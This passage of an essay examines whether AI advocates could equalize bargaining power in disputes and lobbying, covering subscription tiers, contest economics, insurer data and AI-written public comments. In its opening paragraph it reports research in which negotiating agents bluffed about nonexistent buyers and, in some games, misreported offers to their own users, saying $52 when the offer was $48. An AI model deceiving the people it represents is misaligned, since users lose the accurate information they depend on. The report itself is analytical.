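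Involving the user also roughly doubled the rate at which agents misled or improperly pressured the other side, for example by threatening to go to other buyers who didn't exist. In 14.3% of games, agents treated their own users similarly. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Pan and colleagues found that this behavior didn't improve the agents' results and happened even with users who gave no real input.

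A false report like that makes a bad deal even harder to notice, because most users would have no other source for what the other side offered. The problem could be more serious in disputes than in sales, since people rarely know what a fair settlement would be. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) has 252 situations for testing personal agents, 182 of them with an institution as the opponent. They include insurance claims, medical bills, rent renewals and the return of a security deposit. These are much closer to the disputes AI advocates are supposed to help with than the sale of a used bike is.

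## Would differences in compute and model tier recreate the inequality?

An insurer or a large landlord can usually afford a better AI advocate than the person on the other side of the dispute, and can run many more copies of it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts such advantages into availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality (how good it is) and quantity (how many they can run).

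Sharp and colleagues define an agent's quality to include its intelligence, speed, and reliability, how it deals with people and other agents, and the software and databases it can use. They expect these advantages to compound, because someone who can run many agents gains more from each improvement in their quality.

Sharp and colleagues argue that market forces could both reduce and increase inequality between users. Companies want as many users as possible, so they will probably offer basic agents at little or no cost. But more computing often improves an agent's work, which creates what Sharp and colleagues call a "pay-to-perform" dynamic. If the returns to extra computing diminish, "good enough" agents could still give everyone most of the benefit. Sharp and colleagues don't estimate which effect is stronger. They cite the price-haggling experiment by Zhu and colleagues as evidence that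 a company's agent can "consistently exploit" a weaker consumer agent, which is a strong description given that buyers with weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more.

### What each price buys

Nearly anyone with an internet connection can now get some AI help for free. In August 2026, OpenAI removed its limit on ordinary text chats for free users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. But Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free accounts can use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* also mentions separate limits on file uploads and data analysis, which a tenant with a long lease and two years of rent records might soon reach.

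The table shows what two leading companies offered individuals in the United States in late 2026.

| Plan | Monthly price | Strongest model | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Limits on files and data analysis |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Higher limits |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Astra, only in tools for work and coding | Higher limits |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Pro | A faster mode at $500 |
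| Claude Free | $0 | Claude Sonnet | Can't hand off tasks |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Claude Opus (Claude Fable costs extra) | Can hand off tasks |
| Claude Max | $100 | Claude Fable, for up to half the weekly allowance | Five times Pro's usage |

The ChatGPT prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the rules on GPT-6 come from its *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives the price of Max, and its *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains who can use the company's best public models.

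Paying $20 changes what the AI can do as well as how good it is. Anthropic's comparison of its plans lists handing off tasks and doing long research as paid features. A free user therefore has an adviser that can draft a letter to a landlord, while a subscriber has an agent that can also work through a folder of documents unattended. Sharp and colleagues make a similar distinction between access to a model and access to a working agent.

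The tenants in the Memphis trial had about $500 a month left after rent. A $20 monthly plan would take 4% of that, and a $100 plan would take 20%. Few of them could keep paying for the $100 plan, but someone with one dispute may need it for only a month or two.

Access can also shrink. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped including its best public model in the $20 plan and offered those subscribers a one-time $100 credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that the company had found demand hard to manage. When computing is scarce, a company has to ration its best model, and people on the cheapest plans lose it first. Subscribers to the more expensive Max plan also get priority when the service is busy.

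For now, a billionaire's chatbot is better than a free one, unlike the phones in Krier's remark that a billionaire's is no better than anyone else's. But Krier was describing where he expects the technology to go. He argues that running the largest model for every task is too expensive, so companies will compress general models into cheap specialized ones, and the cost of an agent will approach zero. Whether he is right depends partly on how quickly cheap models catch up with expensive ones.

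### How far behind the cheap models are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines each model's results on many tasks into an Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, the current version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It dates from late October 2026, and its scores aren't comparable with those from earlier versions.

Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a set of results from late November 2026, lists the low-cost model Muse Ember with a score of 36 at $0.14 per task and Meta's stronger Muse Wonder with a score of 44 at $6.95. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, which Anthropic released in September, with a score of 50 at $10.85. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 14 points higher than Muse Ember and costs about 78 times as much.

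However, a given level of ability doesn't stay expensive for long. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 62 on the older version of the index at $3.14 per task. By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested a Meta model that scored 61 at $0.55. A buyer who waited three months could get almost the same score for less than a fifth of the price.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, put more pressure on prices. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three of them were comparable to leading closed models at between a half and a sixth of the price. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose developer had announced plans to release the weights but hadn't yet done so, matched GPT-5.5 but remained behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The best open models therefore seem to be some months behind the best public ones.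 They also aren't free to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Willison (2026) thought might be the best value available in August, takes up 167 gigabytes, so most people would have to pay a hosting company to use it.

Preparing a case with an AI advocate needn't cost much. Suppose the advocate reads a 300-page file fifteen times and writes 100 pages or more of notes and drafts. It would read roughly 2 million tokens and write roughly 100,000, where a token is about three quarters of a word. This would cost about $0.31 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at the prices Willison gives, and $20 with Anthropic's best public model, at the prices in the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

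Paying $20 for a leading model is worthwhile in a $10,000 dispute if it even slightly improves the chance of winning. Most people could afford that for one important dispute, but they may not know that the choice of model matters, since participants in Anthropic's office market couldn't reliably tell which results came from the weaker agent. For a $150 parking dispute, the free model is the sensible choice, but an opponent with hundreds of similar disputes could spread the cost of a better model across them.

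Money can't buy access to every model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers couldn't evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public when it launched Claude Fable 5. A withheld model gives an ordinary company no advantage over its customers, because neither can use it. The danger is that an AI company could use such a model in its own disputes or share it with a few favored partners.

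### When extra effort stops mattering

If the rich side's AI advocate is always a few months ahead, falling prices might not help the poor side catch up. The contest formula, in which a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, shows when lower prices would help.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. The poor side has only 1 to spend, so it buys one unit. The rich side can spend as much as it likes and does best by buying nine units, because a tenth would cost 1 but raise its chance of winning only from 90% to about 90.9%, a gain worth about 0.9. The poor side therefore wins 10% of the time.

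Now suppose AI cuts the cost of effort to a tenth for both sides. The poor side can buy ten units of effort, but the rich side's best response is to buy 90, so the poor side still wins 10% of the time.

The result changes if effort beyond ten units adds nothing, perhaps because the judge has already heard every argument worth making. The rich side then has no reason to buy more than ten units, which the poor side can also afford.

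| Price of a unit | Poor side's effort | Rich side's effort | Poor side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no ceiling | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.1, no ceiling | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1, ceiling at 10 units | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5, ceiling at 10 units | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.2, ceiling at 10 units | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.1, ceiling at 10 units | 10 | 10 | 50% |

While effort is expensive, neither side reaches the ceiling, so it makes no difference. Once the rich side reaches it, further price drops help only the poor side. AI advocates can therefore equalize bargaining power only if effort is cheap and the poor side can reach the ceiling.

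Units beyond a real ceiling would probably still help a little. If each unit beyond the tenth counted a tenth as much as an ordinary one, the rich side would buy 116 extra units, and the poor side's chance of winning would be 32% instead of 50%. The rich side would stop at ten units only if extra ones were worth less than 4% of an ordinary one, or less than 0.4% if the prize were 1,000 instead of 100. Diminishing returns that protect the poor side in a small dispute may therefore not protect it in a large one, where even a tiny improvement in the odds is worth paying for.

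### Does extra computing stop helping?

The returns to computing diminish on the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that the highest setting used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest and raised the score from 58 to 66. The last step up in effort increased the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76 and added one point.

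A test score may poorly predict the outcome of a dispute, though. Most tests compare an answer with a fixed standard, but a lawsuit often compares one side's work with the other's, so a small difference in quality could decide the case. Results for Claude Opus 5, a slightly older Anthropic model, show how much this can matter.

| Measure | "High" effort | "Max" effort |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (older version) | 61 | 63 |
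| Cost per index task | $1.23 | $2.34 |
| Rating on professional tasks | 1606 | 1720 |

The professional ratings are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). They measure performance on work such as analyzing spreadsheets, and they resemble chess ratings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. If they translate into results as chess ratings do, the "max" version's 114-point lead means its work would beat the "high" version's about 66% of the time, which is a bigger advantage than the two-point gap on the index suggests.

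The simple contest formula gives almost the same answer. A side that spends 1.9 times as much as its opponent, as in the table, should win 66% of the time. The comparison is rough because the costs and ratings come from different tasks. But on the professional tasks, the last step up in effort cost 25% more per task and added 27 rating points. That gives a 54% chance of beating the setting below, close to the formula's 56%. In direct comparisons of professional work, extra computing seems to keep improving the chance of winning up to the highest setting.

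The more expensive model isn't always better. Opus 5 cost 20% less than Claude Fable 5 but scored 146 points higher on these tasks, which would give it a 70% chance of winning. A company that signed a long contract for Fable 5 in June could have been at a disadvantage in July against a customer who knew to use Opus 5.

Nobody seems to have measured how the chance of winning a legal dispute changes as one side buys more computing. The closest legal evidence is the demanding test that Zhang and colleagues described, on which the best AI score more than tripled in five months but reached only 25%. AI systems therefore still have much room to improve at difficult legal work, and a side with the newest model can do things that its opponent's older one can't.

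The evidence from negotiation is mixed. In Liang and Xu's experiments, a middling model avoided nearly all money-losing deals, so a stronger model had little room to improve on that measure. But a stronger model took a larger share of the surplus, and the experiments don't show what one side would gain by paying for extra reasoning.

Which situation applies probably depends on the dispute. If the law gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit and she took 60, the tenant needs a letter with the dates and the relevant statute. A free model can write it, and more computing can't change the fact that the landlord missed the deadline. If the landlord says the tenant ruined the floor and the tenant says it was already worn out, the result may depend on who makes better use of photographs, invoices and earlier rulings. The better-funded side can spend longer improving its case.

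Many disputes that bring poor people to court are relatively simple. Engstrom and Engstrom cite estimates that debt collection grew from about one in nine American civil cases in 1993 to one in four in 2013. A debt case often depends on a few facts, such as whether the collector owns the debt, has the amount right and sued in time. Here a cheap AI advocate could get a debtor close to the best result any advocate could, although a debtor who owes the money will still lose. In a complicated discrimination or medical case, the advantage from better AI is likely to last much longer.

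### Many agents on one case

A company can also run many agents at once. Sharp and colleagues worry that individuals and small organizations won't be able to afford to run large groups of agents. Anthropic's largest individual plan, Ultra, allows ten times the weekly usage of its $20 plan, while a business can pay for as much computing as it wants.

The number of agents a company runs can overstate its advantage, because the company usually has many disputes. A landlord with fifty agents and fifty disputes has one agent per dispute, the same as each tenant. The landlord gains an advantage in one dispute only by assigning more agents to it, and how much the extra agents help depends on how hard it is to find useful arguments.

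Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of finding an argument that would win the case. If ten agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. A side with 500 agents would then have almost no advantage over a side with fifty. But if each agent's chance is only 0.1%, ten agents have a 1% chance of success and 1,000 have a 63% chance. Extra agents help most when a winning argument exists but is very hard to find, as in a dispute with a million pages of documents. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their searches are not fully independent.

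Quantity could also favor ordinary people. Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions and 10,000 residents whose agents immediately form a coalition and name a single price. Each resident needs only one agent. Their advantage comes from the number of residents, which the factory can't match by running more agents.

### The data that insurers keep

Two identical models can give different advice if one has better information. Engstrom and Engstrom, who wrote before ChatGPT's release, argue that legal technology will mainly help the "haves" because companies with many similar disputes own the most useful data. Published court decisions are available to everyone, but most cases settle, and companies usually keep the amounts confidential.

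Their main example is Colossus, a program that many large American car insurers have used to put a price on injuries. Before Colossus, an experienced employee typically added up a victim's medical bills, multiplied the total by two or three, and adjusted the result. With Colossus, the employee enters details of the injury, the treatment and even the victim's lawyer, and the program calculates a range for the settlement. Some insurers don't let employees offer an amount above that range without a supervisor's approval.

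The consulting firm McKinsey found that Allstate's payments fell by about 20% for claims that went through the program Colossus. Former insiders and court testimony suggest that some insurers left large settlements out of the data or lowered the results. This doesn't prove that victims got less than they deserved, because the program also made it easier to detect fraud. After regulators investigated, Allstate paid $10 million and changed how it handled claims, but the investigation found "no systemic underpayment".

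Victims' lawyers could have rejected the lower offers and gone to trial, but Engstrom and Engstrom explain that they mostly didn't, for financial reasons. The median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000 in 2005, which would bring a lawyer a fee of only about $5,500. Many clients also needed money quickly. McKinsey had advised Allstate to "Win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law".

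AI advocates could weaken that strategy. On a $17,000 claim, a 20% cut is worth $3,400. If an AI advocate could take the case to trial for $300, a victim who could wait would have good reason to refuse the low offer. An insurer that faced thousands of such refusals might have to raise its offers.

The victim's advocate would still lack data on what the insurer paid other people with the same injury. A company might gather that data over time if its AI handled 100,000 accident claims and recorded the results. The company would then be a repeat player on the victims' side, with data to rival an insurer's. But users would have to share their outcomes, which a confidentiality clause in a settlement may prohibit.

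Engstrom and Engstrom also describe software developed with Walmart that predicts how a lawsuit will end and what it will cost, partly from the identity of the plaintiff's lawyer. The company can settle with people who have strong cases and good lawyers, and fight the rest. Universal AI advocates would make this strategy less effective, because few opponents would have bad representation. But the company, like the insurer with the unclear policy clause, could still settle strong cases before they produced a ruling. In many states, judges decide whether damages are reasonable by comparing them with past awards, so if mostly weak cases reach a verdict, the standard for everyone else falls.

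These effects have limits. Engstrom and Engstrom acknowledge that a company sometimes gains by sharing its information, because sharing can avoid an expensive trial, and that plaintiffs' lawyers know something about past settlements. Their prediction that the best tools will remain unevenly distributed looks weaker now that anyone can use a powerful model for $20. Their argument about private data still holds.

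### Experts and mistakes

Cheap AI makes what it can't provide more important. Suppose both sides of the $10,000 consumer claim have the same excellent model, and an engineer's inspection of the faulty product would change the probability of winning by 15 percentage points. The inspection is worth $1,500 to whichever side it favors. If it costs $1,200, a company will pay for it, but a consumer without savings may be unable to, even though it is a good investment.

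People also differ in how well they can check what an AI tells them. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured on a test of factual knowledge, at 67%. But when it didn't know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, and roughly a quarter of all its answers were wrong. The questions are deliberately difficult, so an AI advocate should make far fewer mistakes about an ordinary lease, though a single invented deadline can make someone lose a case.

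A company's lawyer may notice such a mistake because she has handled a hundred similar cases. A tenant can ask a second AI to check the first, which costs little and should catch many false citations. The second AI is less likely to catch an error in the tenant's own account, such as leaving out a notice they didn't realize was important. An experienced lawyer would know to ask for the notice, and a good AI advocate might too.

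Checking the other side's AI is harder still. When a company uses software to find the documents it must hand over in a lawsuit, its lawyers first label some of them as relevant or irrelevant. Engstrom and Engstrom point out that a single misleading label could hide an entire type of document. In newer systems, the labeling happens over many rounds, so an opponent can't easily reconstruct what happened. A consumer's AI advocate can miss the documents the company left out even if it reads every page the company provides.

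In *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022), the law professor Drew Simshaw warned that AI could create a two-tiered legal system. Poor people might get inferior help from AI while others keep their human lawyers, or only expensive law firms might be able to use legal AI effectively. Free chatbots and $20 plans have made the second outcome less likely, at least for routine work, but they don't prevent the first. Even if a tenant and a landlord both used Claude Fable 5.2, the landlord could still pay a lawyer for an hour to review what it wrote.

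## Could AI advocates offset unequal lobbying?

Landlords, insurers and employers can also try to change the law that governs their disputes. In the $10,000 consumer claim, a cap on damages cost the consumer more than any difference between the two sides' advocates. An industry that persuades a legislature to impose such a cap gains in every similar dispute. Galanter listed this power to shape the rules among the advantages of repeat players.

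### Why lobbying is lopsided

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organize better than large groups with little at stake per member. Suppose a rule would let ten banks charge an extra fee. Each bank would gain $30 million, and 100 million customers would lose $4 each. The customers would lose $400 million in total, and the banks would gain only $300 million. But a bank can profitably spend $1 million on lobbying if this raises the chance of getting the rule by four percentage points, while a customer who spends an hour writing a letter gives up more than $4 worth of time.

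Like the policyholders with the unclear insurance clause, customers also have a reason to free ride, which means letting others pay. Ten cents from each customer would fund a $10 million campaign against the rule, but those who gave nothing would escape the fee too. Banks can also free ride, but ten firms can easily see who isn't paying, and one bank might find it worthwhile to fund their whole campaign alone.

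Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this problem by offering something that only members get. AARP, which represents older Americans, attracts members partly with discounts.

Spending in Washington fits Olson's argument. Organizations spent about $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Legis1, which compiles lobbying disclosures, ranks the US Chamber of Commerce first, with $71.2 million. The 50 biggest spenders included no labor unions, and AARP, ninth with $22.3 million, was the only one that wasn't a company or a business or professional association.

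In 2015, large corporations and their associations spent $34 on lobbying for every dollar that unions and public interest groups spent, according to New America's *There Wasn't Always This Much Corporate Lobbying* (2015). When the political scientist Lee Drutman asked 60 corporate lobbyists to name their leading opponents on a current issue, none named a union or a public interest group, he reported in Good Authority's *What we get wrong about lobbying and corruption*.

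The companies that would supply AI advocates are also lobbying more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

### What the money buys

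It is much harder to show that the biggest spenders get what they want. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) followed 98 federal policy issues for four years. To find the issues, the researchers asked lobbyists picked at random from disclosure reports what they were working on. They then interviewed people on the other sides and collected data on more than 1,200 organizations.

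An organization's resources were almost unrelated to its success. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, every correlation was below 0.1. Similarly, when the researchers compared whole coalitions, the richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how they measured resources.

Even powerful coalitions often failed. Telephone companies and consumer groups wanted to abolish a 3% phone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organized against them and only two House members voted no, but the bill ran out of time in the Senate. The budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut then disappeared. According to *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the book that came out of the project, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy.

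Leech and her colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between money and success. When one side mobilizes, its opponents usually do too. Rich and poor groups also often work together. In a campaign for AIDS drug funding, for example, pharmaceutical companies contributed $5,000 each, and activist groups, which had public sympathy, contributed $500 each.

Despite these results, a group might lose by cutting its spending. Spending won't predict the winner if each side matches the other. Lawyers in New Jersey's pay disputes canceled each other out in the same way.

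A small effect can also be very valuable. If a change in the law is worth $1 billion to an industry, lobbying that raises its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $10 million. A study of 98 issues could easily miss an effect that small.

Hojnacki and three colleagues, writing in Good Authority about the same 98 issues, report that business and citizen groups succeeded equally often against opposition. Without opposition, business had a clear advantage, often succeeding while officials mostly ignored citizen groups. Businesses could pursue many issues at once, whereas citizen groups had to save their limited resources for the biggest fights.

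According to a Cato Institute review, the book found that the concerns of poor people were absent from the congressional agenda. The review also describes how easily groups could defend existing policy, often without mobilizing. This favors whoever won earlier fights, protecting a tax break an industry obtained twenty years ago but also a tenant's existing right to withhold rent.

The evidence is also old, since the issues date from around 2000, a decade before the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts on independent election campaigns. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the same sides are still winning.

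### How much influence ordinary citizens have

The political scientist Martin Gilens compared policy with public opinion. He collected polls on 1,779 proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and estimated how many people at low, middle and high incomes supported each one. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy, while economic elites and business groups had substantial influence.

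The word "independent" matters because people with middle and high incomes usually want the same policies. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) reports that Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win* found the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time. When the groups disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often.

In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens (2015) replied to critics that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want without having influenced the outcome. On this view, they get them because the affluent happen to want the same policies, so they have no protection when their interests diverge from those of the affluent.

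Peter Enns, the critic Gilens was replying to, later challenged the statistics behind the original finding. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), he objects that Gilens looked only at policies on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. An invented example with four types of policy shows how this can mislead.

| Policy type | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that became law |
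|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

The affluent like types A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like types C and D more than the affluent do. The poor support B more than A and D more than C, and in each pair the type they support more also becomes law more often. But a line fitted through all four types is flat, so the opinions of the poor seem not to matter.

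The example doesn't prove that the poor have influence, either. Support among the affluent also rises from A to B and from C to D, so lawmakers could be listening only to the affluent. Enns agrees that Gilens's data can't show whether lawmakers respond more to one income group than another. But he found that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of interest groups.

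Types A and C have equal support among the affluent, and C is far more popular with the poor, but A passes more often. Enns found a similar pattern in the real data. The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to him that this sounds close to the usual view that the affluent have more influence. Enns doubts that it is a real advantage, because lawmakers don't know how support differs between income groups and would have little reason to follow that difference. Gelman's *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026) records their exchange.

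Neither of them thinks we can learn much about the very rich from these data. The "affluent" in Gilens's study are people at the 90th percentile of income. In 2022, that meant a family income of about $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. So the claim that ordinary people have no influence is weak, but billionaires may still have far more.

### Expertise, access and campaign money

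AI advocates could help most if lobbying works mainly by giving officials good information. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tested whether lobbying works this way, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. The paper used lobbyists' campaign donations as a sign of which politicians they knew.

When a politician moved from a health committee to a defense committee, for example, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to start working on defense too. If clients had paid only for knowledge of health policy, those lobbyists would have had little reason to switch.

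Expertise also mattered. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but were more willing to deal with experts from the other party than with its other lobbyists. Experts and well-connected lobbyists both earned more, though the premium for connections was more consistent. When Congress became more interested in an issue, specialists' earnings didn't rise, apparently because nonspecialists began lobbying on it. Expertise therefore seems to have been fairly easy to find even before AI.

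Connections are harder to replace. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) describes a study of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their annual revenue fell by 25% as soon as the senator left Congress, although they knew just as much about policy as before.

AI can supply the expertise. It can read a 1,000-page bill overnight, find the clause that affects renters, estimate its cost and draft an amendment. A citizen group with five employees could then follow hundreds of bills instead of ten, and oppose businesses on obscure issues where businesses now lobby unopposed. This is the best argument that AI advocates could make lobbying more equal, because citizen groups did as well as businesses when the two sides opposed each other.

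The benefit might be smaller than that comparison suggests, though. Some business requests, such as one for Army helicopters, went unopposed because few people had reason to object. Citizen groups also chose which issues to lobby on, so they may have done well partly because they picked ones the public cared about.

AI could also help the officials lobbyists try to persuade. Members of Congress faced 19,315 bills and other legislative items in 2023 and 2024, and each has only about 15 aides. Bombardini and Trebbi explain that companies fill the gap with information that may exaggerate the jobs at stake or the harm to a member's district. An aide with a good AI could check those figures in minutes, even if no citizen group had noticed the bill.

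But cheaper expertise doesn't give a member of Congress more time. Suppose a member can take 20 meetings a week. If AI raises the number of groups with a well-prepared request from 100 to 1,000, a group's average chance of a meeting falls from 20% to 2%. A lobbyist who can get a client one of those meetings then becomes more valuable.

AI advocates can't supply campaign money either. Corporations spent a record $646 million on federal politics in the 2026 midterms, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a company may also influence a politician by threatening to fund a challenger. If the politician gives in, the company doesn't have to spend the money, so spending figures can understate its power.

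### Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents

Krier argues that agents could overcome the disadvantage of large groups. In his example, 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" to bargain over a factory's emissions. Agents could do part of this very quickly. They could find everyone the smoke would affect, explain the health risks and ask what each person would accept.

People who know about a common problem still have to share the cost of solving it. Suppose the factory has the right to emit the smoke, which would do $300 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $3 million in total. The factory would give up its plan for $2 million. The residents' agents propose that everyone pledge $210, and that the deal go ahead if at least 9,600 people do.

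Each resident would rather be one of the 400 who don't have to pay. If every other resident independently has a 96% chance of pledging, the coalition has about an even chance of reaching its target, but any one pledge has only about a 2% chance of deciding the result. Pledging therefore gives a resident an expected benefit of about $6 (2% of $300) at an expected cost of about $105. An agent that served only its principal's financial interests would advise against pledging, and if all the agents gave that advice, the coalition would collapse.

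The agents could require all 10,000 residents to pledge, so that every pledge is decisive. That stops the free riding, but then one person who doesn't mind the smoke, or ignores the message, can block the deal.

Some real people would pledge anyway, out of fairness or concern for their neighbors. Agents could hold the money and return it if the coalition fell short of its goal, which would reassure people who are willing to pay their share but don't want to be the only ones. So AI could make such coalitions much more common, though still not reliable.

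If the factory needs the residents' consent, Krier suggests that they join a "bargaining club", in which everyone privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines these into a single offer. He argues that people would have no reason to exaggerate, because everyone gets the same price and an excessive demand could prevent a deal.

If a single price has to satisfy everyone, the most demanding resident sets it. If 9,999 residents would accept $100 and one insists on $1,000, paying everyone the same price raises the total from $1 million to $10 million. Krier proposes that people who repeatedly demand too much lose voting weight or pay a fee based on the price they claim. A voluntary club can't impose these penalties on someone who refuses to join, so the proposal depends on a government with the power to enforce them.

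The coalition also needs a credible threat. Residents can stop the factory if it needs their consent. Otherwise, they have to offer money, sue or influence the officials who regulate it. Votes are the most obvious threat for a large group, since ten thousand votes could easily decide a city council election. Bombardini and Trebbi note that AARP gives nothing to candidates and relies on its ability to mobilize members.

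An agent can't guarantee those votes, though. The ballot is secret, so nobody can check whether residents voted as their agents promised, and most residents will care about other issues by election day. A politician may take a threat more seriously from 500 people who spend an evening at a public meeting than from 10,000 agents that joined a coalition in a second, because the 500 people have shown they care enough to act.

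Politicians also have trouble making binding commitments. Krier acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to misuse it later, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against the government. A council could accept the residents' deal this year and give the factory its permit next year. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make such reversals more embarrassing. They might, but the residents would still have to stay organized.

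The factory, meanwhile, has a permanent interest in the permit and someone whose job is to get it.

### AI-written comments and letters

Federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a new rule. Sharp and colleagues warn that rich organizations could use many AI agents to overwhelm these consultations, but they also expect agents to help citizens draft proposals and run campaigns.

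Mass fake comments existed before generative AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal produced nearly as many alone, about 7.7 million, but the commission still repealed the rules.

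AI made such comments harder to recognize. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government what he had done.

Letters to legislators have the same weakness. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators in 2020, some written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with response rates differing by less than two percentage points. The experiment shows that even a model from 2020 could pass for a constituent, but not that the emails could change a vote, because replying takes a legislator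 little effort.

In 2025, the air pollution agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the comments came through CiviClick, an AI-powered campaign platform, and that some of the supposed senders the agency contacted said they hadn't written them. The agency's board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. Nobody can tell whether the comments changed the result, but the vote was close enough that they could have.

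Federal agencies have good reason to discount the number of comments they receive, because a comment period isn't a vote. An agency has to respond to each significant point, whether one letter raises it or 10,000 do. Staff can group identical letters and answer them together. AI makes this harder by wording every letter differently, although agencies can use AI to sort letters by argument. If they can't keep up, they may read everything less carefully, as judges might with crowded dockets.

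If officials come to assume that most letters are AI-written, sincere letters will lose influence too, much as good cover letters did on Freelancer.com. This would hurt ordinary citizens more than companies whose lobbyists can meet officials in person.

One good comment can still matter, because a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Suppose a resident's AI advocate discovers that an agency estimated a factory's pollution with wind data from the wrong valley. The agency would have to address that error even if the factory's supporters sent 20,000 letters. The resident needs no connections or campaign money to point it out, though the factory can pay engineers to defend the estimate and lawyers to challenge the final rule.

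## What rules could make AI representation more equal?

Legislatures and courts can also decide how much a richer side's money helps it in a dispute. What they should do depends on their goal. A government that wants everyone to have a competent advocate can pay for one. If it wants both sides to have equally good advocates, it may also have to restrict the richer side.

### Enough help or equal help

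The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued for equal legal resources in *The Equalization of Legal Resources* (1988). In *Undercutting Justice* (2020), Agmon explains that Wertheimer would limit the richer side in some civil cases to the resources of the poorer side. Philosophers call this leveling down. The usual objection is that it makes one person worse off without helping anyone else. Agmon replies that the objection fails within a lawsuit, because whatever weakens one side helps the other.

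Agmon's own argument for equality starts from a common defense of courts in which opposing lawyers argue before a neutral judge. The idea is that each lawyer presents a one-sided case, the biases cancel, and the judge can work out the truth. That only happens if both lawyers do their job about equally well, which is unlikely when clients get the lawyers they can pay for.

Agmon also points out that if Wertheimer's proposal limits a company to what a tenant with no money can spend, neither side can present a proper case. Agmon would therefore have the state guarantee each side enough resources for the type of case and stop the richer side from using more than its opponent. Two rich companies could still spend freely on suing each other.

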